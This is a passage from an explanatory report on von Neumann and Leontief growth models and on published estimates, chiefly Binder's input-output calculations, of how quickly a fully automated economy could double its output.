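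Slow processes get similar treatment. If a power plant takes three years to build, a plant one-third complete is one good and a plant two-thirds complete is another. Delay can greatly reduce growth. If one machine becomes two after one period, the growth factor is 2 per period, but if this takes two periods, the factor is only √2 (about 1.41) per period.

### Parts of an economy that can grow alone

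Von Neumann assumed that every process uses or makes at least a little of every good, to guarantee a single growth factor. Otherwise, he explained, the economy might break up into disconnected parts. Taken literally, the assumption requires a cement works to use or make some insulin, though the amount can be arbitrarily small.

In *A Generalization of the von Neumann Model of an Expanding Economy*, Kemeny, Morgenstern and Thompson (1956) replaced von Neumann's assumption that every process uses or produces every good with much weaker conditions. Every process must use at least one good, some process must be able to make each good, and the total output must have a positive value. A solution still exists, but there may be several growth factors, up to the number of goods or processes, whichever is smaller.

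Suppose the two-good economy also has rabbits, which multiply fivefold each period and eat only wild grass. A growth factor of 5 then satisfies all the conditions, with rabbits as the only product and a price of zero for machines and energy. A factor of 2 also satisfies them, with the usual output of machines and energy and a price of zero for rabbits. Hamburger and colleagues call the higher factor a "rabbit rate". A search for the largest growth factor will find it even if nobody wants rabbits, so they suggest setting minimum outputs for the goods the economy has to produce.

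The mathematician David Gale restored a single growth factor in another way. According to Zalai, Gale required every plan that satisfies the conditions on quantities to produce every good. This rules out the rabbit economy, which can expand without making any machines.

Automation makes this technical point more important. Vagliasindi defends von Neumann's original assumption as realistic when every process employs workers and workers consume most goods, because food and clothing are then inputs to everything, including steel. If robots do the work, making steel no longer requires food or clothing, and the industries that make robots, machines and energy can expand even if the clothing industry does not grow. Von Neumann's growth factor for those industries alone can be higher than for an economy that must also feed and clothe its workforce.

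### Reaching the fastest growth through trade

Von Neumann proved that the right prices exist, but not that buyers and sellers would find them. *Universal Growth in Production Economies* (Brânzei, Mehta and Nisan, 2018) studies this problem in a variant of the model.

In the main example, Producer A can turn one unit of good A into 0.99 units of A, or one unit of good B into 0.1 units of A. Producer B can turn one unit of B into 0.99 units of B, or one unit of A into 10.2 units of B. If both keep their own goods, the economy shrinks by 1% each period. If they swap everything, one unit of A becomes 10.2 units of B and then 1.02 units of A, so the economy grows by 2% every two periods. Growth stops if Producer B keeps even 2% of its output.

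The producers need no planner. Each producer divides its money among the goods in proportion to how much each good contributed to the producer's output in the last period. The supply of each good is then split among the producers in proportion to their bids. Brânzei and colleagues prove that under this rule the economy grows without limit whenever any allocation would let it do so, and that in the long run it grows as fast as possible. The gap between the producers in the most efficient cycle of trade and everyone else also widens without limit.

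This result is encouraging for a decentralised machine economy, but the proof requires that a producer who lacks one input can use enough of another instead. In the two-good economy, no amount of energy can replace a missing machine. The producers in Brânzei and colleagues' model also spend all their money on inputs and consume nothing.

### Objections, and what robots change

Zalai reports that in 1974 the economist Tjalling Koopmans praised the paper's methods but called it "not very good economics". Kurz and Salvadori reply that Koopmans was judging the model by the standards of a theory about scarcity, when its subject is what an economy can reproduce.

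Von Neumann's treatment of labour was unrealistic for the economies of his day, as critics argued, because no country can double its workforce in a year by doubling its supply of food. But it is a fair description of a fully automated economy, which makes its own robots and supplies them with electricity and spare parts instead of food.

The objection about natural resources still applies to an economy of robots. Kurz and Salvadori stress that the model includes natural resources but treats them as plentiful. The economy uses land and ore, and more of the same quality is always available. In 1814 the economist David Ricardo wrote that profits would never fall if every addition to capital brought a new piece of fertile land with it. A machine economy would likewise need new mines and sites, about 1,000 times as many after ten doublings. If the new ones were worse, the lists of inputs and outputs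 for each process would change. In the two-good economy, if poorer ore raised the energy needed for a machine from 0.4 to 0.6 units, the growth factor would fall from 2 to 1.73.

Consumption by owners also slows growth. The calculation in HET Website's *Von Neumann System* implies that if owners consume a share *c* of their interest income, growth per period is (1 − *c*) times the interest rate. For example, the two-good economy grows by 50% per period instead of 100% if its owners consume half of their income, and doubling takes 1.7 periods instead of one. Automation could increase the share of the surplus that is consumed, because people who no longer work still eat, but their food comes out of the surplus instead of counting as an input to production. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes whether machines are technically able to replicate from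 whether their owners save enough to pay for it. The von Neumann growth rate reflects only what is technically possible, so it is an upper limit on actual growth.

The model also assumes a fixed list of processes, which leaves out technical progress and so usually underestimates growth. Adding a process can never lower the maximum growth factor, because it need not be used, and a good enough one raises it. If an invention cut the machines needed for a unit of energy from 0.3 to 0.2, the two-good economy would grow by a factor of 2.29. This objection applies with or without robots, but AI that improved production methods would make a fixed list go out of date faster.

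Constant returns are a poor assumption for a system as small as Feynman's Autofac, which could not make its own steel efficiently. The assumption is safer for a large industrial country, which can double its steel output by building more plants like those it has. Robots make the assumption safer still, because they can staff the new plants.

The answer also depends on having complete lists of inputs. When Hamburger and colleagues applied the model to American data from 1919 to 1947, they got growth factors between 1.92 and 2.39 a year, which they considered unreasonably high. The factors were so high because the data recorded what industries bought from each other in a year but left out labour and the stock of machines and buildings. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds that stock, and the rate at which it wears out, to modern input-output tables.

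## What a closed automated economy must produce

### Leontief's input-output tables

Von Neumann's model needs a list of what every process uses and makes. The closest equivalent for a real economy is an input-output table, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The table has one row and one column for each industry. The steel column lists what steelmakers bought from every industry in a year, and the steel row lists who bought the steel.

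Dividing each entry in a column by the industry's total output gives the inputs needed for one unit of output. In his Nobel lecture, *Structure of the World Economy*, Leontief (1973) called these lists of inputs "cooking recipes". In his made-up example, producing a dollar's worth of raw materials takes 34 cents' worth of other goods and 29 cents' worth of labour.

Ordinary input-output tables keep labour and household purchases outside the block of industries. Leontief pointed out that a wider study can add rows and columns for outside flows. In a closed automated economy nothing remains outside, so the table has to include an industry that makes the machine workers.

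A Leontief system is simpler than von Neumann's model. Each industry makes a single good without by-products, uses inputs in fixed proportions and has constant returns to scale (Nikaido 2018, *Hawkins–Simon Conditions*). There is only one way to make each good, and a computer can easily solve a system of several hundred industries.

### Covering the economy's own needs

An economy can grow only if it makes more than it uses up. If it makes only one good, producing a unit must use up less than one unit of that good. If it makes several, each industry's direct use of its own product isn't enough to show whether the economy can grow, because making the industry's other inputs can use up that product too.

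In the two-good economy of the previous section, a machine takes 0.2 machines and 0.4 units of energy, and a unit of energy takes 0.3 machines and 0.1 units of energy. This economy can cover its own needs if two numbers are positive:

1 − 0.2 = 0.8

(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6

If the first number is positive, making machines uses up fewer machines than it produces. If the second is also positive, the two industries have something left after supplying each other. If making a machine took 2.5 units of energy instead of 0.4, the second number would be −0.03, and the economy would run down even though each industry still used little of its own product.

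Counting everything in energy shows why. Making a machine takes 2.5 units of energy and uses up 0.2 machines, so each machine takes 2.5/0.8 = 3.125 units in total. Producing a unit of energy takes 0.1 units of energy and uses up 0.3 machines, so it takes 0.1 + 0.3 × 3.125 = 1.04 units in total, more than it yields. With the original recipe, it takes only 0.25.

The general version is the Hawkins–Simon condition, which requires a positive determinant for the first industry on the list, for the first two together, for the first three, and so on through the full list. In economic terms, every group of industries must be able to produce what its members need from one another.

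*David Hawkins and the making of the Hawkins-Simon conditions* (Parys, 2021) traces the Hawkins-Simon condition to a model of a growing economy that the philosopher David Hawkins published in 1948. The model relied on a false mathematical claim. Herbert Simon sent Hawkins a counterexample, and they published the correct condition together in 1949. Simon also noticed that an economy able to produce one basket of final goods can produce those goods in any other proportions. The surplus that now goes to households could therefore consist entirely of machinery, once the economy had the plants to make it.

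Giorgi (2023), in *Proofs of the Hawkins-Simon Conditions and Other Related Topics*, counts more than 60 equivalent conditions. Under one of them, the economy can cover its own needs if every eigenvalue of its table is smaller than 1 in size. An eigenvalue is the number by which the table multiplies a mix of goods whose proportions it leaves unchanged. Making 100 machines and 100 units of energy uses up 50 of each, so 0.5 is an eigenvalue of the two-good table. The growth factor of 2 from the previous section is 1 divided by this eigenvalue.

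### Adding capital and growth

That growth factor is calculated as if production used up all its machines each period. Most real capital lasts years, so an industry needs a large stock of it but replaces only a small part each year. Hawkins's 1948 model included such stocks, and Leontief, who was working on the same idea, wrote to tell him that he had reached it first.

Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses an equation of the same kind. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, output has three uses:

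output = inputs used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

When every industry grows at the same rate *g*, this becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. For each dollar of that output, *A* gives the inputs used up, *D* the capital replaced each year and *K* the capital the industry must hold. The economy holds *Kx* of capital, so growing at rate *g* takes *gKx* of new capital each year.

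Suppose there is only one industry. Each dollar of its yearly output takes 50 cents of inputs, 10 cents of replacement and a capital stock of 60 cents. Then

1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.6*g*

so *g* is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 per year, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.67, or about one year.

The formula from the first section, *g* = *s*/*v* − *d*, gives the same answer. A dollar of output leaves 50 cents after paying for inputs, so the capital-output ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Depreciation is 0.1/0.6, or about 17% of the capital each year. If all of that 50 cents is reinvested, *s* is 1 and *g* is 1/1.2 − 0.17 = 0.67, or 67% a year. A whole country has a higher ratio than 1.2, partly because its capital includes houses, shops and hospitals.

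With two industries, the proportions between them matter too. In this invented example, all capital consists of equipment:

| To make $1 of | Materials used up | Equipment used up | Equipment replaced each year | Equipment held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Materials | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1.00 |

The fastest-growing mix is $8 of equipment to $3 of materials. Production uses up all $3 of the materials and $1.10 of the equipment. Replacement takes another $0.70 of equipment, which leaves $6.20 for new capital. The two industries together hold $7 of equipment, so they grow at 6.2/7 = 0.89 per year and double in about nine months.

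For hundreds of industries, a computer finds the mix by solving an eigenvalue problem. The growth equation can be rearranged as

(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Kx* = (1/*g*)*x*

where *I* is the table that leaves every mix unchanged. The left side is the total output needed to build a second copy of all the economy's capital, including the inputs to the inputs and the upkeep of the plants involved. In the fastest-growing mix, this total has the same proportions as the economy's yearly output and is 1/*g* times as large.

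In the one-industry example, building the copy would take a year and a half at the starting rate of output. The economy doubles sooner, in about a year, because new capital starts producing before the copy is complete. The equation assumes no delay before new capital produces, so construction lags would slow growth.

The equation can have many solutions, but some require a negative output of at least one good, which is impossible. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest *g* for which every output is zero or positive.

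### Filling the tables with American data

Binder takes *A* from the BEA's detailed tables for 2017, using the 398 goods that he can match to an industry. The 2017 tables were still the newest detailed ones in 2026, because the underlying business survey is held only every five years and the BEA needs years to compile the results.

Binder builds *K* in two steps. The BEA publishes the value of equipment and structures for only about 70 broad industries, so he gives each detailed industry the capital-output ratio of the broad industry it belongs to. He then uses a breakdown of capital into about 60 types of asset and assigns each type to the industry that makes it. If an industry holds 60 cents of capital per dollar of output and a quarter of that capital is trucks, it needs 15 cents' worth of trucks per dollar of output. Where the breakdown is missing, he uses the average for the whole economy.

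To get *D*, he multiplies these amounts by yearly depreciation rates, typically 10–20% for equipment and 2–4% for structures. He also adds public infrastructure that industry relies on, including $4.9 trillion of roads and $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

The tables record how much plants produced in 2017, when many stood idle at night and on weekends. Robots could run them for longer. If the plants in the one-industry example doubled their hours, they would need 30 cents of capital per dollar of output. If capital wears out with age, replacement costs would also halve, to 5 cents per dollar of output, and growth would rise from 0.67 to 1.5 per year. If it wears out with use, replacement costs would stay at 10 cents and growth would rise to 1.33 per year.

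Binder assumes that capital wears out with age rather than with use. This assumption makes little difference under emergency utilisation, when plants run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes. He calculates that growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower if wear depended on use.

The figures for how much more plants could produce are less certain. The Census Bureau asks factories about this directly, but its survey does not cover mining, utilities or construction. For these, Binder relies on general statistics on capacity and working hours, such as the 40-hour week in construction. Construction is the largest sector in the mix of industries that grows fastest, so the result depends heavily on how much more construction equipment could do if it ran day and night.

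### Robots and computers in place of workers

To replace labour, Binder adds two industries to the table, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every industry buys computing in proportion to its wage bill, because AI must replace the thinking of all its workers. It also needs robot bodies for the share of its workers who do physical work.

He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it can replace about four full-time workers who each earn $70,000 a year. An industry therefore needs about 10 cents' worth of robots for each dollar it pays in yearly wages for physical work.

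For computing, Binder starts from a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ calculations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many. It costs $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking. The server can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so one server can replace about 130 workers. Replacing them therefore takes about 5 cents of data-centre capital per dollar of their yearly wages.

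Suppose that, per dollar of output, an industry pays 30 cents in wages, 20 cents of it for physical work, and already holds 60 cents of capital. Replacing all its workers would require 2 cents' worth of robots and 1.5 cents' worth of data-centre capital, raising its total capital by only 6%. If robots and computing were both ten times as expensive, the total would rise by 58%.

The estimate for computing is much less certain than the one for robots. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match a brain spans a factor of 10,000, but Binder's pessimistic case is only ten times the central figure. If matching a brain took 100 times the central figure, the same industry would need $1.50 of data-centre capital per dollar of output, more than twice its other capital. Computing would no longer be a minor cost, at least until AI became more efficient.

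The two new industries, humanoid robots and data centres, each need their own recipe of inputs. No industry yet makes humanoid robots on the scale that cars are made, so Binder blends the inputs of four existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. He assumes that robot factories need as much capital as car factories. For data centres, he uses the recipe of ordinary data-processing firms but raises electricity from 0.8% of revenue to 3.8%. About half of the data centres' capital is semiconductors.

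### The fastest-growing mix

With these costs included, the calculation gives a doubling time of about a year. The economy that grows this fast has very different proportions from today's:

| Sector | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
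| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six existing sectors in the table produce about a tenth of American output today, but would produce more than three-fifths of output in a closed automated economy. Robots and data centres together would make up only about 2%. An economy of self-replicating machines would mostly put up buildings and make ordinary industrial equipment. Binder cautions that these shares use current prices, which would change as the economy shifted towards heavy industry.

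The fastest-growing mix of output contains no consumer goods, because no industry uses them to make anything else. Suppose the equipment-and-materials economy also makes clothing. Each dollar of clothing uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement equipment, and requires an equipment stock of 50 cents. If the economy makes $2 of clothing for every $8 of equipment, it must raise its output of materials from $3 to $4.25. Making the clothing and the extra materials ties up equipment, so growth falls from 0.89 to 0.63 per year.

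The table is decomposable, a term Giorgi uses for a table whose industries can be split into two groups, at least one of which buys nothing from the other. In a table that can't be split this way, producing anything requires some output from every industry. Binder's appendix states that every sector has a positive share of the fastest-growing mix, but that is guaranteed only for a table that can't be split. Goods that only households buy have a share of zero.

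The same applies to services for households. Binder argues that the growth rate does not depend on whether AI can also replace doctors or babysitters. He says the same of lawyers, but their case is less clear because firms buy legal services and the 2017 recipes include them.

Other leftovers of human work remain in the recipes. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* cites a mining company that buys lunch for its workers, which appears in the tables as an input to ore. Offices, drivers' cabs and payroll services also remain, although a robot workforce would not need them. Binder finds that removing these items speeds up growth, and that the largest savings come from offices and other commercial buildings.

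### Weaknesses of the method

Many of the weaknesses are familiar from other uses of input-output tables. *Input–Output Analysis* (Miller and Blair, 2009), a standard textbook, has separate sections on changing recipes, differences between plants, broad sectors and imports.

Fixed recipes can work well over short periods. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But that economy still employed people. An automated economy would replace all its workers and raise machinery's share of output sixteenfold, so its recipes would probably change much more.

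Part 3 argues that the changes would speed up growth. Firms chose today's recipes to save expensive labour, often by using more machinery. If robots and computers cost about 8% of a worker's wage, firms could use more labour and less machinery. American tables going back to 1947 suggest that this matters. The growth rate Binder calculates from them, treating labour as free, more than halved over seven decades as factories replaced workers with machines. Using 2017 recipes therefore probably makes his estimate too low, as long as the extra plants can get materials as easily as existing ones.

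The tables also describe the average plant, whereas growth depends on what the next plant needs. New plants could do better than average. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant that is more productive than 90% of the others gets roughly 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only about a third of such differences to causes that AI could remove, such as poor management. New plants could also do worse than average, for example if the best sites were already taken.

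Another bias makes the estimate too high. The capital figures are net of depreciation, so an older machine counts for less than a new one. Suppose a $100 machine works equally well for ten years and loses $10 of its value each year. A factory with machines of all ages holds about $50 of capital per machine, but has to pay $100 for each one it adds. The tables therefore understate the capital needed for growth with equipment like this, though not with machines whose output falls in proportion to their value. Binder does not estimate the size of this effect.

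The calculated growth rate changes little when the economy is divided into fewer, broader sectors. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder repeats the calculation with 71 sectors instead of 398. At emergency utilisation, with robots and computing included, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.71 per year, so using broad sectors does not seem to inflate the estimate.

However, this comparison can't show a shortage of a particular part. With 398 sectors, it still counts a dollar spent on a common lathe the same as a dollar spent on a specialised tool that only one firm can make. The "vitamin parts" of the NASA-style factories could be a tiny share of a sector's sales, and a shortage of them could still stop its expansion. Even the detailed version has capital-output ratios for only about 70 industries, so it can't identify an unusually capital-intensive product within one of them.

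Binder's treatment of imports causes a similar problem. His closed economy has to make every input itself, including those that American firms now import. The model assumes that it could make these with the recipe of the most similar American industry. But the American plants in that industry may make different products, and the country may lack some of the skills and equipment needed for the imported ones. The result is therefore more realistic for a large group of trading countries than for the United States alone.

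International business can greatly distort the figures. Multinational companies book profits in Ireland on goods they make elsewhere, which makes Irish output look large compared with the country's factories. Binder calculates growth of 1.14 per year from Irish data, about twice the average of 0.54 for the other advanced economies he examined. He treats the Irish result as a data error and excludes it.

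*K* also omits inventories, the stocks of materials and unfinished goods that factories need to keep running. These stocks have to grow along with the rest of the economy. If the one-industry economy held inventories worth five weeks of output, its capital requirement would rise from 60 to 70 cents. Growth would fall from 0.67 to 0.57 per year, and the doubling time would rise from 1.04 to 1.2 years. Part 3 partly corrects this omission by counting the time that materials spend in transit and in production.

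Binder counts only equipment and structures as capital, while official statistics also include software and research. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy with fixed technology, because a second steel mill needs its own furnace but can run a copy of the first mill's software. New sites would still need some engineering and programming. The calculation also leaves out the development of the AI itself, because it assumes that full automation has already arrived.

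## Estimates of how fast a machine economy could double

Most published estimates of the doubling time of a fully automated economy using today's production methods fall between one and two years. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate about a year using two short calculations. Binder reaches a similar estimate in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using the input-output tables described in the previous section. In Part 3, he redesigns production for an economy with cheap labour, which reduces the doubling time to less than ten months.

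| Method | Main assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output compared with factory capital (Davidson and Hadshar) | US manufacturing in 2022; all value added becomes new capital | 2 years, or about 1 year or less after adjustments |
| Robot payback (Davidson and Hadshar) | A $100,000 robot does $240,000 of work a year | 5 months, or about 1 year or less after adjustments |
| Input-output tables with free labour (Binder, Part 1) | 2017 recipes and plant hours; everything reinvested | 1.1 years |
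| Input-output tables with costs and delays (Binder, Part 1) | Emergency utilisation; robots, computing, costlier mining and construction lags included | 1.2 years |
| Input-output tables with costs, delays and household consumption (Binder, Part 1) | People consume almost half of the surplus | 2.2 years |
| Redesigned recipes (Binder, Part 3) | Everything reinvested; short construction lags; no rise in mining costs | 4.5 to 9.5 months |

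### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar start with American manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value (sales minus purchased materials and services) using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (They print billions, but the figures are trillions.) If all that added value took the form of new factories and machines, building a second set would take 5.4/2.6 = 2.1 years.

This division ignores compounding, which shortens the doubling time, and depreciation, which lengthens it. A ratio of 2.6 to 5.4 means growth of 0.48 per year, so doubling takes 1.4 years if new plants start work as soon as they are finished. If 8% of the capital wears out each year, growth falls to 0.40 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

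Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for labour, which accounts for very roughly half the cost of making new capital, and for the cost of the robots themselves, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh both. They treat construction time as a minor factor, because firms in a hurry have built very ambitious factories in less than a year. They also assume that AI control would make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time from two years to between six months and a year. Nearly all of the improvement comes from this last assumption, which is a guess. They first estimated a sixfold gain from better workers and better-run firms, then lowered it to a twofold to fourfold one because new factories take time to build.

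The calculation also covers only manufacturing. Value added excludes the electricity and ore that factories buy, but the industries that supply these have to double too. The result is therefore right only if power plants and mines produce as much value per dollar of capital as factories do, and power plants produce much less.

Their other method, to which they give less weight, compares the price of a robot with the value of its work. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much work, and they double this because AI control would make it as productive per hour as the most productive people. That makes $240,000 of work a year from a machine costing about $100,000, so the robot pays for itself in five months.

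Payback is not the same as doubling, because the robot's price covers only a small slice of the factory that made it. Suppose the owner spreads the factory's cost over ten years. If the factories themselves must double in one year, a single year's robots have to pay for a whole new factory, and the factory's part of the price rises tenfold. The answer then depends on how large that part is, which Davidson and Hadshar do not specify. If it is a fifth of the $100,000, the doubling time *T*, in years, has to satisfy

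240 × *T* = 80 + 20 × 10/*T*

in thousands of dollars. The left side is what the robot earns and the right side is what a new robot and its share of a new factory cost. The solution is 1.1 years. If the factory accounts for half of the price, *T* is about a year and a half, and if it accounts for all of it, two years.

Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years at this stage, partly because doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks. They then halve the figure, assuming that human engineers and managers account for half the cost of a robot and that AI would replace them almost for free, which gives about a year or less. In the main text, they put the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but in the appendix they conclude that it is a few years.

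### Plant hours and the cost of replacing workers

Binder's tables include the suppliers that the factory calculation leaves out. He computes the von Neumann growth rate for four levels of plant use. "Full production" means plants work at full capacity during the shifts they already staff, and "nonstop" means they run all 168 hours of the week. Each cell gives growth per year, with the doubling time in brackets.

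| Plant use | Free labour | With robots and computing | Robots and computing ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Nonstop | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

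The 0.61 figure is closest to a measurement, because it uses only recorded purchases, capital and output. The emergency figure relies on what factory managers told the Census Bureau they could produce if they had to, and few have tried to produce that much. The nonstop figure is a theoretical ceiling, because equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out, even if robots change them faster than people do. The ceiling also drops by about nine percentage points if capital wears out with use instead of age.

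The gain from longer hours varies widely by industry. Binder puts construction at 40 hours a week, mining at 46 and utilities at 140. Running nonstop would multiply hours by 4.2 in construction but only 1.2 in utilities. He expects a robot economy to fall between emergency and nonstop use.

Paying for robots and computing lowers growth at emergency utilisation only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79, because robots and computing are a small part of the capital that production needs. If both cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.46. A robot body would then cost $300,000, which is a severe assumption because it is twice the top of Davidson and Hadshar's range for today's humanoids.

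The computing half is uncertain, because the plausible range for the computing power needed to match a human brain extends to 100 times Binder's central figure. At that upper end, the one-industry economy of the previous section would need $1.50 of data-centre capital per dollar of output, on top of 60 cents of ordinary capital. If servers and their buildings lost a fifth of their value each year, replacing them would take 30 cents of every dollar of output. Growth would fall from about 0.6 to 0.05 per year, and doubling would take around 15 years. Replying to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agrees that computing costs 1,000 times higher could be a strong drag on growth, but expects this to be short-lived because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

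### From the maximum rate to a realistic one

Binder next adds two further costs and then lets people consume some of the output:

| Growth per year | Current | Emergency | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With mining and fossil fuels needing twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
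| With household consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The lags average one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. The allowance for mining and fuel is small. Binder expects that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

Consumption lowers the emergency figure by 0.27, slightly more than robots, mining and delays put together. To estimate it, Binder uses a model of saving named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later:

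*g* = (*g*\* − *ρ*)/*η*

Here *g*\* is the growth rate when people consume nothing, and *g* is the rate the planner chooses. The discount rate *ρ* measures impatience, including the fear that a catastrophe will prevent people from enjoying the future. The parameter *η* measures how fast extra goods lose value as people get richer. If *η* is 1.5, an additional dollar of goods is worth 1.5% less to someone who consumes 1% more.

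A dollar invested now grows at rate *g*\*. If consumption grows at rate *g*, the value of an extra dollar of goods falls by *ηg* a year because people are getting richer, and by a further *ρ* because they are impatient. The planner has no reason to save more or less when *g*\* equals *ρ* + *ηg*, which gives the formula.

An *η* of 1.5 and a *ρ* of 0.1 per year reproduce Binder's results to within rounding. With these values, people reinvest about 54% of what is left after replacing worn-out capital. Published estimates of *η* run from about 1 to 2. With *ρ* at 0.1 and a starting value of 0.59, the doubling time is 1.4 years if *η* is 1 and 2.8 years if *η* is 2. Impatience has a smaller effect. Lowering *ρ* from 0.1 to 0.01 with *η* at 1.5 shortens the doubling time by about four months.

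The model may not apply to a world of competing states and companies. Binder gives the example of two equal countries that could each grow at 0.80 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. Rivals might therefore save far more than a planner concerned only with consumption would. But nobody has observed how households would save when capital can grow by more than half in a year, and the studies behind *η* come from economies with returns of a few per cent.

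Binder's August 2026 essay gives a simpler estimate, that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This implies growth of 0.83 per year with full reinvestment, close to the emergency rate before mining costs and lags. If the full-reinvestment rate were 0.59 instead, an economy reinvesting half its output would double in about 28 months, or slightly less because delays reduce growth less when growth is slower.

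### Other countries and other researchers

To check that his result was not peculiar to American data, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 tables with 45 sectors. Among the countries he kept, Germany had the lowest rate, at 0.39 per year, and France the highest, at 0.68. The average was 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years. Besides Ireland, he excluded the United Kingdom, whose rate of 0.92 he attributes to faulty capital data. Including both would have raised the average to 0.60.

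The figure for the United States is 0.54 with these coarser tables and 0.61 with the detailed ones, so more detailed tables might raise the other countries' figures by a similar proportion. Binder found no reliable data for China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector. He expects it to grow somewhat faster because its industries use more labour and less machinery.

These comparisons all use the same method, so they test only the data. Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is not independent confirmation either, because they credit him and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's series, with suggesting the factory calculation. In May 2026, Binder revised Part 1 to make the costs of robots and computing more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates. Readers have questioned his treatment of chips, batteries and scarce metals, but nobody appears to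 have published an independent recalculation. One would be useful, especially since Binder says he wrote the technical appendices with heavy help from AI.

Economic growth models provide more independent evidence, though they include much less detail about industry. Hanson's 2001 model, described in the first section, gave a doubling time of 18 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine nine objections to explosive growth and conclude that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly accelerate growth about tenfold. If growth started at 3% a year, output would then double every 2.3 years. Both results concern the value of output, which can grow at a different rate from the number of machines.

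None of the calculations estimates how likely such growth is. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), he argued that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about its probability.

### Redesigning production for cheap labour

The 2017 recipes suit an economy with expensive labour and low interest rates, but full automation would make labour cheap and interest rates high. Part 3 of Binder's series estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it used recipes suited to those new conditions, chosen only from methods that exist or once existed.

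Part 3 starts from a rate of 0.68 per year, compared with 0.59 in Part 1. It leaves out the extra cost of mining and shortens construction lags to the fastest times on record, with no waiting for permits. All its rates assume emergency utilisation and include the cost of robots and computing.

| Changes to the 2017 recipes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 12 months |
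| Remove offices and services for workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also improve management, use shorter-lived equipment and use more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Remove offices and services; use older recipes for goods comparable in physical units | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Remove offices and services, improve management, use shorter-lived equipment; use older recipes for all comparable goods | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

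Binder's own central range is 1 to 2 per year. These are maximum rates, so consumption would lower them too. With the same saving parameters as before, a growth rate of 0.88 per year falls to 0.52, which gives a doubling time of 1.3 years, and 1.84 falls to 1.16, which gives about seven months.

Binder is most confident about the change to offices and services, which mostly involves going through the tables and deciding which purchases only people need. Some items are harder to judge. Firms without employees would need no advice on employment law but would still need contracts and audits, and he calls his split of such services a crude estimate. He also takes a flat 10% off vehicles and process buildings to account for cabs, bathrooms and locker rooms.

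**Better management.** Better management has a modest effect on growth in Binder's calculation, though less of this part is based on data. Official figures on how far the best plants outperform the average cover only manufacturing, and he assumes a 10% improvement in other sectors. He also assumes that half of each gain saves only labour, which hardly matters once labour is cheap.

**Shorter-lived equipment.** An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. Almost everything the machine makes comes too late to matter, so a cheaper machine that wears out sooner is the better investment. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, and another does the same work but costs $70 and lasts ten. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable machine costs $6.40 a year and the cheaper one $8.90. At 70%, the durable machine costs $70 a year and the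 cheaper one $49.

The principle is sound, but the size of the saving is uncertain. The upper figure of 1.41 uses limits on how far designers could cheapen each type of capital, and these limits are guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not based on any measurements. On its own, this change would raise growth from 0.68 to a little under 0.85. About half of the gain comes from cheaper buildings and other structures, whose foundations would still have to carry the same load.

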